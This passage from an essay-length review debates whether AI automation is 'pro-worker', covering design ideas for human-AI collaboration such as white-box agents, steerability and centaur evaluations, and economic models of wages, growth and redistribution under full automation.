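| Income for two hours | Before AI | AI costs $60 per diagnosis | AI costs $90 per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | up to $200 | $180 | $120 |
| Each other worker | $120 | $180 | $120 |
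| All three | up to $440 | $540 | $360 |

At $60 the specialist may lose up to $20, but the others gain $60 each. Total pay rises and inequality falls, even though the AI has automated a task and created no new ones. This is a problem for a table that labels automation "not pro-worker" without qualification.

The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the AI's seller lacks the market power to charge $90 per diagnosis. At that price, the two other workers gain nothing and the specialist loses up to $80. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that owners of AI might capture the benefits in this way. The second is that six customers are willing to pay. If the service gets cheaper as supply grows, workers will receive less than $90 an hour. The third is that enough people are waiting to enter, because with only the specialist in the model, automation can lower pay, the outcome Brynjolfsson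 called the Turing Trap.

AI diagnosis could reduce the value of doctors' training while letting nurses and other staff do more. In 2021, the United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons and about 3 million for registered nurses. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that personal computers and the internet, which gave people new abilities, mainly helped workers who were already well paid. They would therefore judge a technology by how it changes the value of different workers' skills, more than by whether its inventor meant to copy a human task.

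Both sides largely agree on what happened in ride-hailing. London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and satellite navigation made that knowledge available to anyone with a phone. In the United States, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. Agrawal and colleagues emphasise the opportunities for new drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the new drivers gained and far outnumber the old ones, but they do not count the technology as pro-worker, because it turned scarce expertise into a commodity.

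The disagreement is mostly about whose gains should count. If "pro-worker" means that no group of workers loses, almost nothing qualifies, including ride-hailing. If it means that workers gain on average, or that the poorest gain, some automation qualifies. The paper's definition doesn't specify which meaning applies, although the word "unambiguously" suggests the strictest one.

Acemoglu and colleagues have a better reply in their example of driverless taxis, which would remove the task that ride-hailing had opened to drivers. In the model, workers gain because the AI does the diagnosis and leaves the care to them. A system that did both would leave them no task to move into. Automating one task can help people who do another, but this is less reassuring as AI becomes more general.

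### Applying the label before deployment

Gans also argues that a technology's consequences are too hard to predict for anyone to tell in advance which tools are pro-worker. The paper's own examples give him a lot of support. Whether patent search is pro-worker depends on what examiners do with the time they save. For the custodial tool, it depends on the employer's intentions. Liftoff is pro-worker only while spaceflight is short of technicians.

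One difficulty is deciding what counts as a new task. Acemoglu and colleagues say tasks can be defined broadly or narrowly, and the choice can change the answer. Comparing two inventions more deeply is a new task under a narrow definition, but a broad one would treat it as ordinary patent examination done well. The census list is a more objective standard, but it works only in retrospect. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was added in 2000, long after people began doing that job.

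A pro-worker tool may also supply the data for a later tool that automates the work. Schneider trained its assistant on reports that its engineers had written, and every correction an engineer makes could help train a version that needs no correction. The paper warns more generally about companies that use their employees' expertise to build replacements for them.

Still, some prediction is possible. The patent study classified inventions from their text and found that the classification was related to later employment. That method works for thousands of patents at once, where errors can average out, but it would be much less reliable for a single product. Some designs are also easy to judge, such as a tool whose developer advertises that customers can replace certified mechanics with untrained staff.

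In an interview with MIT Sloan, Johnson said the key test is whether people can do things that nobody has done before. The article suggests that managers ask at the start of a project whether the system will make human judgement more useful or less necessary, and whether it will create new responsibilities. These are sensible questions for a manager who wants to help workers, but they would be much less useful for awarding a subsidy, because a company could promise new responsibilities to get the money and later cut staff.

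Treating the label as a forecast and checking it would be more reliable. For the patent tool, the office could record whether examiners find earlier inventions they would have missed, whether courts overturn fewer of the patents they grant, and what happens to examiners' pay and numbers. For Schneider's assistant, the company could track experienced and inexperienced engineers separately, since an average might hide a loss for one group. It would also need to include people who don't use the tool, because they may bear some of the losses.

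## How to design AI systems for collaboration

Nobody can be sure in advance which products will raise workers' pay, but developers can still design AI so that a person takes part in the work. Engineers have proposed this since about 1960, and some early proposals were more specific than most current talk of "human-centred" AI.

### Licklider and Engelbart

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work that prepares for a decision. He had recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, for example by plotting graphs so that he could compare them.

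The computers of the day were little help with this because they took so long to use. In one example from *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, an officer directing a battle formulates a problem one day, spends the next with a programmer and gets the answer the following week, although the calculation takes only 47 seconds. Licklider therefore wanted machines that many people could use at once, displays on which a person and a computer could both draw, and languages in which a user could state a goal without spelling out every step.

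J.C.R. Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis", one of the founding papers of this tradition, treats collaboration as a long and valuable but temporary phase. Licklider thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what people regard as their own work, and that the period of working together might last 10 years or 500.

Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* treated a person's abilities as those of a single system made up of the person and the language, tools and methods they had learned to use. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a brick to a pencil and measured how much it slowed handwriting. He proposed to build a workstation, and described an architect sketching a building on a screen while the computer does the calculations and tracks the consequences of each change. He planned for his team to use its own tools to build better ones. In 1968 the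 team demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and a screen that two people in different places could work on together.

Engelbart expected his users to need a lot of training, which fits the idea of new expertise better than the idea of a product anyone can use immediately. Later AI research mostly went in another direction. Stefik (2023), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI*, describes a split between systems that could learn and systems built to collaborate, with no overlap between the two.

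### Agents that show their work

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, want to revive the older tradition with a research agenda for AI agents. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think too much AI research goes into it, partly because of economic incentives and the culture of computer science. Autor and James Manyika, a Google executive, had made a similar point a year earlier in the subtitle of *A Better Way to Think About AI*, which asks "Why fixate on automation?" if AI is ready to collaborate.

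Unger and Narayanan begin their agenda with "white-box agents", which would show the user their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate products. Developers usually judge today's agents by the final output. The steps leading to it may be hidden, or so unlike how a person works that seeing them doesn't help. A user who can't follow the steps can only accept or reject the result.

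Unger and Narayanan illustrate this with a thought experiment about software. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read and change. Another program then compiles it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that is almost impossible for people to read. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which developers had trained coding agents to produce binaries directly. A programmer who wanted to change one feature would have to ask for a new program and hope it was right. Unger and Narayanan think programmers would find this dystopian, and that such agents would replace them instead of extending their abilities. In their view, most other professions are in roughly this position now, because a model trained only on finished paintings can produce another painting but cannot guide anyone through making one.

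The thought experiment explains well why readable steps matter to someone who wants to take part, but it is less convincing about who gets replaced. Being able to read source code lets programmers contribute, but it doesn't give employers a reason to keep them. Software has the most readable output and the best records of how people work, yet it is also among the fields where agents have gone furthest in working alone.

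Showing everything an agent does is not enough to make its work readable. Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12people at a large technology company who used agents every day for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026). Ten often watched the agent's running log for mistakes, and one caught an agent looking in the wrong folder, but most found the logs illegible. One participant without a technical background said, "I basically trust it." A log can also be misleading, because a model's written explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

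It may be more useful for agents to show their decisions. The researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026), a study of agents that do long research tasks, complained that agents made choices about matters of taste without telling them and dropped promising hypotheses without giving a reason. One became less willing to delegate long tasks after such a choice went badly. Another, whose agent sometimes laid out the options with reasons, reported taking its top recommendation 80% of the time. That could mean the recommendations were mostly good, or that he had stopped thinking about most of them.

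*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring progress by verifiability, defined as how often a person's judgement of an agent's output is correct. If an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right, a reviewer who approves everything without reading scores 80%. If the agent improves to 95 right answers, the same reviewer scores 95%. Verifiability therefore needs to be paired with a second measure, such as the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch, which is zero for this reviewer in both cases.

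### Agents that keep up with a conversation

Unger and Narayanan also want agents fast enough for live interaction. They compare current agents to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes whenever you ask a question. You could delegate work to that colleague but not have a conversation, and Licklider's officer had the same problem with a slower computer.

According to widely used design guidelines, which Pu and colleagues cite, people keep their train of thought if a computer responds within about a second and start to lose attention after about ten. Many agents take several minutes. Smaller models, faster chips, and training models to reach an answer in fewer steps would help. But people may lose the time saved by a faster agent if they have to correct more mistakes, so it is more useful to measure how long it takes to get a result worth keeping.

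Until agents are that fast, developers can try to make the wait more useful. While an agent ran, 11 of the 12 people interviewed switched to other work, and seven ended up on their phones or social media. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own. Sidecar follows the agent's work and lists decisions the agent made without asking, along with a few directions to explore. The user can discuss half-formed ideas there without the agent acting on them, then send the good ones to the main chat.

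Sixteen people tried making a web application or a video with and without Sidecar. With it, they spent less time switching away, felt more involved, and considered alternatives they said they would not have thought of. They also noticed gaps in their instructions that would otherwise have shown up only in the finished product. But their mental workload rose, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were the hardest to use.

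The evidence is encouraging but limited. The study had only sixteen participants, and much of the result is how they felt, so it supports conclusions about attention better than about the quality of their work. The higher workload is also ambiguous, because some of it was extra thought about the problem, which participants welcomed, and some was the effort of reading another window.

### Agents that people can steer

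A fast agent whose work is easy to read may still give its user no good moment to intervene. Wang and colleagues want agents to recognise when a task could go in several directions and let the user choose, while handling small steps alone. They measure steerability by giving an agent an instruction partway through a task and comparing what it then does with what the person wanted. They also propose scoring how accurately the agent understands what the user intends by a request, and how much it improves over repeated sessions with the same person.

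These measurements need data that hardly anyone has published. Collections of ordinary chatbot conversations exist, but open records of developers working with coding agents are scarce. A standard coding benchmark records only whether the program passed, so the result is the same whether the developer had to correct five misunderstandings or none. Tests that the AI writes for its own code do not solve this, because the user then has to check the tests as well.

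How much steering people want varies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five roles for the user, each leaving more to the agent than the last: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A lawyer might want to be a collaborator on an unusual contract and an observer on routine filing, which a single autonomy setting for the whole product would not allow. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents lacked some of the abilities needed for effective collaboration.

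Even a well-placed choice doesn't help if the user has stopped paying attention. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people check agents' work, said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that generating everything with AI was making his coding skills rusty. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current designs cause these problems by making people responsible for catching mistakes with almost no means of doing so, and by eroding the skills that checking requires. They want developers to give the needs of the person overseeing an agent as much weight as the agent's capability.

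### The shortage of records and their double use

White-box agents would have to learn from records of the steps and revisions behind a piece of work, which Unger and Narayanan call process traces. Programmers have published enormous numbers of these, because code repositories also keep the code's history. Law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable. For example, a hospital's files might contain a radiologist's final report, but not the diagnosis she considered first or the detail that made her drop it.

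Recording people's screens would capture some of this, but not their reasons for what they do. To learn those, a developer would have to ask experts to explain themselves as they work, which would take up their expensive time and may change how they work.

Unger and Narayanan describe a "quiet gold rush" for such records. They mention Mercor, a company devoted to collecting them, and Meta, which they say is studying its own employees to replace them. Companies mostly use the data to build more black-box agents, though Unger and Narayanan think the same data could be vital for white-box ones.

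The weakest part of the plan is that collecting more data on how people work makes collaborative agents possible, but no more likely than agents that replace workers. Suppose a developer buys a record of a lawyer reviewing a contract in 12 steps. The developer could use the same record to train a model that carries out all 12 steps, or one that proposes each step and shows the alternatives. A model that can propose all 12 steps well can probably carry them out too. A lawyer who refuses to sell such records gains little protection if other lawyers sell theirs. How developers use the data depends on what they are trying to improve, and so partly on how they test their systems.

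### Scoring a person and an AI together

Most tests ask a model a question and score its answer, with nobody else involved. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they reward developers for improving what the model does alone. Even the evaluation of *ChatCollab* (Mitchell, 2024), a Stanford system that let people and AI agents join the same software team on Slack, mainly compared its agents' work with that of three earlier systems of AI agents.

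Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task jointly. The name comes from chess, where "centaurs" are teams of a human and a computer. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which runs the project, each evaluation has to specify who the person is and what training is allowed, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The score depends on two inputs:

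*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

Here *Y* is the team's performance, *K* is the amount of computation and *L* is minutes of human time. Setting *K* to zero gives the score of the person working alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the score of the AI alone. Testers can also work out how much an extra minute of the person's time adds to the team's performance.

Suppose a lawyer working alone for 30 minutes scores 70 out of 100 on a contract review, and two models use the same amount of computation.

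| | AI alone | AI with 30 minutes of a lawyer's time | Average gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 84 | 0.13 |
| Model B | 72 | 90 | 0.60 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank model A first, giving its developer no reason to learn from model B, whereas a centaur evaluation would rank model B first. But if the lawyer costs $120 an hour, her half hour adds ten points over model A alone for $60. An employer who values a point at less than $6 would still use model A without a lawyer. Employers can therefore use the test to see both where people add value and where they don't.

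The choice of test users matters just as much. The imaginary Aviation Maintenance Automator would score very well in a centaur evaluation with untrained users, even though it would make mechanics' expertise worthless. Testing experts and beginners separately would reveal this. If both reach the same score with the tool, employers have little reason to pay for the expert. If the tool widens the expert's lead, it probably makes expertise more valuable. A joint score is a better guide than a solo score to how well an AI works with people, but it does not measure whether the AI benefits them.

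Centaur evaluations remain rare. Studies with people cost money, are harder to repeat exactly, and require skills in experimental design that many AI teams lack. Simulated users would be cheaper, but researchers don't yet widely trust any simulation. The Stanford lab suggests recruiting crowd workers, comparing models inside products that people already use, or running competitions for human-AI teams. It says its own evaluations are still in preparation, so it has not yet shown that a different test leads developers to build different systems.

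### Whether waiting for people costs too much

Systems that explain themselves and wait for approval may lose to cheaper ones that do neither, which was Gwern's argument against tool AI. A study of Anthropic's staff, discussed in Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), gives this argument some support. The staff's agents spent more time waiting for human input than working, so human attention was the bottleneck. But Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike an idle engineer, an idle agent may cost very little.

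Well-placed human checks can be less burdensome. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined what users wrote about OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Users were content to set limits before a run or review the result afterwards. One kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human". They objected when the agent asked again about something they had already approved, or asked in a place where they could not answer. These findings support using a few well-chosen checks, but also less human involvement during the work than Unger and Narayanan hope for.

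Unger and Narayanan's emphasis on speed answers part of the objection, because users would spend less time waiting for the agent. But, as with the insurance claims, the person would still take just as long to do her part. If she needs five minutes to respond and the agent takes 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes, her share of the time in each round rises from 20% to 94%, so an employer in a hurry would have even more reason to remove her.

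They also say that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation, and they want demand from these businesses to help steer development. Some suppliers also see a market. Amazon's *The modern productivity paradox* describes a lab that is building agents "not to outthink humans, but to work with us", although this is only a stated aim. Relying on this demand works only if automation continues to disappoint, because human checks are worth paying for in fewer cases as agents become more accurate. Suppose a five-minute check costs $10 and catches half of an agent's mistakes. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, the check pays for itself when a mistake costs more than $200. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, that threshold rises to $2,000.

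Wang and colleagues reply that interaction will remain useful as models mature, because people change their goals and discover new uses as they work. This is a better reason for collaboration than catching errors, since users would still have to tell a flawless agent what they want. But it is a reason to involve whoever decides what the work is for, and in many jobs that is the manager or the customer rather than the worker who used to do it.

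## The case for building AGI and automating all work

Unger and Narayanan want to keep people involved in the work that AI agents do. People who want to build AGI would rather remove the need for a person, because human time limits how much a hospital, laboratory or factory can produce.

### Abundance and the cost of delay

AI companies hope much of the gain will come from research. Amodei has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Jones (2026) describes how this could raise growth. AI agents would first automate most programming, including the work of improving AI. Companies could then run billions of copies as research assistants, working perhaps 100 times faster than people, to invent better chips, robots and medical technologies. The robots would then automate physical work.

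The start-up Mechanize makes the boldest version of the case. Its founders openly aim to automate all work, and *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported the backlash on social media when one of them announced the company. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares adult work today with child labour. Farming families used to put children to work from about age five because they could not afford to do otherwise. Machines made those families richer, parents stopped sending children to work, and governments banned most of the child labour that remained. The founders expect later generations to see adult labour as unnecessary too, and perhaps as inhumane.

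The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since many people who clean offices at night would gladly stop if they could still pay the rent. Acemoglu accepts part of it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he called it "fantastic" that automation spares people back-breaking tasks. But children who stopped working had parents to support them, while adults would need another source of income.

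The founders also think delay leads to preventable deaths, because fully automated research could find cures sooner. About 60 million people die each year. If such research would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 15 million more deaths.

By the same arithmetic, if haste added one percentage point to the chance that AI kills everyone, the expected death toll would be about 80 million, more than that of five years of delay. Jones is optimistic about growth, but he estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's output per person. He also warns that the harms could arrive before the benefits. So the prospect of saving lives justifies going faster only if doing so adds very little risk.

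### Whether full automation is avoidable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that the choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them is false. In their view, each technology becomes possible once certain others exist, and somebody then invents it. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and a professional army, although their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years.

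Nuclear power, which the United States nearly abandoned, is one obvious counterexample. Barnett and colleagues answer that moving away from it was easy because coal and gas could take its place. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent this. They accept human cloning as an exception, but say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

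Some proponents of full automation think it is more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because a company or country that insisted on keeping human workers would fall behind. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, calls this view "technocalvinism". His *Technocalvinism* rejects the idea that technology is wholly predetermined and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. The historical examples do not rule this out, because they show that a useful invention is hard to suppress but give little evidence of how employers will use it or how soon it will spread. Acemoglu gave Cowen an example of employers using similar machines differently. When Japanese, South Korean and some German carmakers introduced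 robots, he said, they also redesigned jobs to create many new tasks, but American carmakers did not.

Barnett and colleagues concede that regulation can delay a technology, and they founded a company to speed this one up. A 30-year delay would cover most of a nurse's career. Their argument is much stronger as a very long-run forecast than as a reason to give up on influencing the next few decades.

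### How the last human tasks limit growth

Whether full automation would bring abundance depends on what happens to the tasks that machines can't do, which Jones calls "weak links". People today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Software makes up about 2% of US output, and Jones estimates that an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

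Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, provide a model that shows why the last tasks matter so much. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. Suppose that machines can do a share *a* of all tasks and that people do the rest. *K* is the amount of machine capacity, measured in workers, and *L* is the number of workers. Each task is necessary, so doing a lot more of one makes up poorly for doing too little of another. With the degree of substitution that they use in their simulations, and leaving out general improvements in technology:

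output = 1 / (*a*² / *K* + (1 − *a*)² / *L*)

The squares appear because machines have to spread over all the automated tasks, while people can concentrate on the remaining ones. The formula holds as long as there are enough machines for people to do only the tasks machines can't.

Adding machines shrinks the first term, but the second depends only on people. With 90% of tasks automated and one worker, the second term is 0.01, so output can never exceed 100, however many machines there are. (One unit is what a worker produces without machines.) Once machines can do everything, they can take over the last tasks too, and the formula becomes:

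output = *K* + *L*

The table compares the two cases. The wage is the amount by which output would fall if there were slightly less labour, which is what competing employers would pay.

| Machine capacity per worker | Output, 90% automated | Wage, 90% automated | Output, fully automated | Wage, fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.2 | 11 | 1 |
| 100 | 55 | 31 | 101 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 86 | 1,001 | 1 |

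Increasing the number of machines per worker from 100 to 1,000 raises output by about two-thirds if people still do a tenth of the tasks, but almost tenfold if they do none. Machines can also produce more machines, so growth can keep compounding in a fully automated economy. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, such an economy eventually grows by 18% a year, compared with about 2% when automation continues at its historical pace.

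Growth may not require automating everything. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and delivering goods, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and the arts. Output can grow without limit while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed. He expects AI to take over all the bottleneck work eventually, after which output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does the scientific work.

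History gives defenders of automation some support. Automation accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the main benefit comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

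But their model also makes them cautious about timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that if AI continues past patterns, the model predicts output only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion would perhaps become detectable some time after 2100. If machines instead improve at the speed of computer chips in every field, growth reaches 13% a year within about three decades. The forecast depends far more on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks than on how good they become at the ones they take over first.

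Acemoglu's scepticism about growth can also support the case for building AGI. In an interview for Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he said that really large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". He doubts that AGI is near, but someone who thinks it is could take this as a good reason to aim for it. He had estimated that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.55% over a decade. A few weeks after the interview, he told Cowen that models had advanced faster than he expected and that he would raise his estimate, though not radically.

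### What happens to wages

In the table, a worker with 1,000 machines earns 86 when she does the last tenth of the tasks, because nothing gets produced without her. She earns 1 when machines can do everything, because an employer will not pay her more than it costs to use a machine.

AI still does only part of a radiologist's job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more of them and that they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a driverless car does the whole job.

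Wages can also fall before machines can do everything. If automation advances faster than the supply of machines grows, displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left, as in the first row of the table. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks people still do | Rise roughly in line with output |
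| Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task |
| Machines can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| A burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then start to recover after about nine years |

With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, a collapse leaves wages at roughly a third of their starting level. New kinds of work do not prevent this. Korinek and Suh treat new jobs as new combinations of small tasks, such as reading a text or deciding whether to try again. When machines can do all the small tasks, they can do any new job built from them. Acemoglu and colleagues rely on new work to raise the value of expertise, so their proposal depends on machines remaining unable to do some tasks, or on society reserving some tasks for people.

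Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, reaches a less alarming conclusion about wages from similar assumptions. In his model, people keep working after AGI because computing power is scarce and each hour of human work saves some of it. If copying an hour of an accountant's work takes computing power worth $30, she can earn up to $30 an hour. But if the economy then grows a thousandfold by adding computing power, she still earns no more than $30. Nearly all the extra income goes to whoever owns the computers, so labour's share of income approaches zero (about 0.1% in the table's last row) even though wages don't.

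Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, then in a competitive economy they would already be working there.

This result differs from Korinek and Suh's because the two use different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that had no computing power at all. In the example above, a worker without any machines also earns 1, so full automation leaves her no worse off than she was without them, but far worse off than when she was earning 31 or 86. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also object to this comparison in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. Economies today are already partly automated, and it is unclear whether workers would gain from automating the rest.

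Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. A zone without AI would still need land and energy, and would have to outbid the machines' owners for them. If machines can do everything, and minerals and other fixed resources earn 10% of income, then by Korinek and Suh's formula ten times as many machines and workers would lower wages by about a fifth. Mechanize's founders accept that pay could fall far. Barnett earlier wrote *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, and *Life after work* repeats the warning.

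Korinek and Suh find that wages can recover after a collapse if AI also does research and keeps making the whole economy more productive, because each hour of human work would then produce more. Labour's share of income would still shrink, since the number of machines would also be growing.

The speed of the change depends partly on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually out of automated tasks. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can suddenly automate it, and people with the skills to do it can lose much of their pay at once.

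### Automating first and sharing afterwards

Mechanize argues that if wages fall, people can live on other income. People already receive pensions, rents and returns on savings, and many own a house or a retirement fund that would become much more valuable. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if US output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults more than $150,000 a year on average. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

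The table shows why economists find full automation attractive. Suppose there are 100 machines per worker and a government stops automation at 90% to protect wages. The worker gets 31 and the owners of the machines get 25. If the government allows full automation instead, output is 101, and a 35% tax on the owners' income would bring the worker's total to 36 and leave the owners with 65. Both are better off than they would be if the government protected the job. A tax that high would probably discourage some investment, but the extra output leaves a lot of room for that loss.

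Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

The argument from redistribution is a strong one against banning automation, but Acemoglu does not propose a ban, and he told Cowen that he doesn't want a regulator deciding which AI is allowed. Pro-worker AI could raise both output and wages, leaving no loss to make up through taxes. The argument applies to pro-worker AI only when AI that replaces workers would have produced more.

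Cowen pressed Acemoglu on whether there was a problem to solve. Cowen thinks automation created the link between mass production and shared prosperity, while Acemoglu argues in his new book that automation broke it. By Cowen's figures, labour's share of US income has fallen only from 62% to 60% once stock given to employees counts as pay. Acemoglu replied that wages grew quickly from the 1940s to the 1970s because new tasks appeared alongside automation. Cowen pointed out that the new tasks often came from machines too. Acemoglu agreed, but said the balance between automation and new tasks can change. Their disagreement is about partial automation, where new tasks can still help workers, so it has little bearing on an economy in which machines can do the new tasks as well.

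### Whether the owners would share

The tax in the example works only if someone can collect it. If people still do the last tenth of the tasks, output falls by more than a third when half the workers stop working. If machines can do everything, the same stoppage cuts output by about 0.5%. Workers would then be in the Turing Trap Brynjolfsson described, with little bargaining power just when they depended on getting a share. Thompson and colleagues worry that shareholders in AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power.

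Barnett and colleagues reply that the rich have never had that much control. If the rich could coordinate to end redistribution, they would already have abolished progressive income taxes. Public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of output in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in the 21st. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht calls this outlook "deep utopia", the belief that people would share if there were enough to go around.

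The record is evidence that democracies redistribute more as they get richer. But it comes from a period when governments and employers needed most people's work, so it cannot show what happens when they don't. Mechanize's founders also point to Qatar, where citizens are about 6% of the workforce and receive generous benefits while migrants do most of the work. Qatar shows that a state can share wealth with people whose labour it hardly needs. But the migrants are not eligible for most of those benefits, so a country's wealth does not automatically reach everyone in it. The founders also reassure only citizens of high-income democracies, which leaves out most of the world.

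Competition might spread some of the gains without any tax, though low prices would do little for people with no income. Cowen argued that cheap open-source models stop AI companies from keeping the profits, so most of the benefit goes to users, as it did with electricity and antibiotics. Acemoglu put the chance that model makers won't dominate at roughly 30%, but said that chipmakers or application companies might then collect the profits.

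Redistribution would not require owners' consent if the public already held a large stake in computing power before workers lost their leverage. Promises to redistribute later are much less secure. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*, the journalist Kevin Roose found that Mechanize had no novel policy proposals for the transition. Failure to redistribute could be dangerous for owners too. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that, judging by history, there would be a risk of revolution if 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find jobs.

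### Whether money can replace being needed

Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to a loss that a basic income would not make up for. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, and knowing this gives people a sense that their effort matters. After AGI, their absence would make almost no difference. Thompson and colleagues add that as people get richer, they may want more work that lets them create or learn, so full automation could take away something they increasingly value.

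Defenders can point out that many jobs offer little fulfilment, and that people can paint, play sport or look after relatives without being paid. Jones thinks people may choose to value experiences that involve other people, such as live music. He also notes that people naturally work less as they get richer and that many enjoy retirement. But someone who had never had a job could not look back on decades of being needed, as a retired nurse can.

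Preserving jobs by design might not solve this either. If a machine could treat patients better than a nurse and a rule kept it out of the hospital to save her job, she would still have her salary and her colleagues, but she would know that her patients would be better off without her.

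## Whether AI development is in fact aimed at replacing people

Few companies are as open as Mechanize about wanting to automate all work, and the critics have little data on what other companies are aiming for. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how much AI development aims at automation. They rely on anecdotes and an informal assessment that firms are not adopting pro-worker tools, but they are still comfortable saying that much of the money and effort in workplace AI is not going toward such tools.

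Some AI development goes into surveillance, which they consider far more harmful than automation. Teleperformance, a call-centre company, has used AI to analyse video from the homes of workers in Colombia and send managers screenshots of people eating at their desks. This harms the workers but does not replace them, so evidence that AI isn't pro-worker does not always show that its makers want to replace people.

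A company can hope to build AGI while selling assistants. Separate evidence is therefore needed for claims about its goals, the tests its researchers use, what customers do with its products, and why they bought them.

### Goals and tests

OpenAI's charter and some sales material support the critics. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, written for business customers, contrasts agents with software that "waits for human input" and promises that agents will make decisions and act autonomously. But a mission statement doesn't show how a company divides its budget, and a customer may want an autonomous agent for one step of a job whose other steps still need people.

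The tests researchers choose are better evidence, because developers train agents to do well on them. OpenAI's GDPval compares a model's finished work, such as an edited news article, with an expert's. The Remote Labor Index gives agents whole remote-work projects and measures the results against contractors' pay. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that such tests fit "a replacement story" because they measure what valuable work an agent can deliver on its own.

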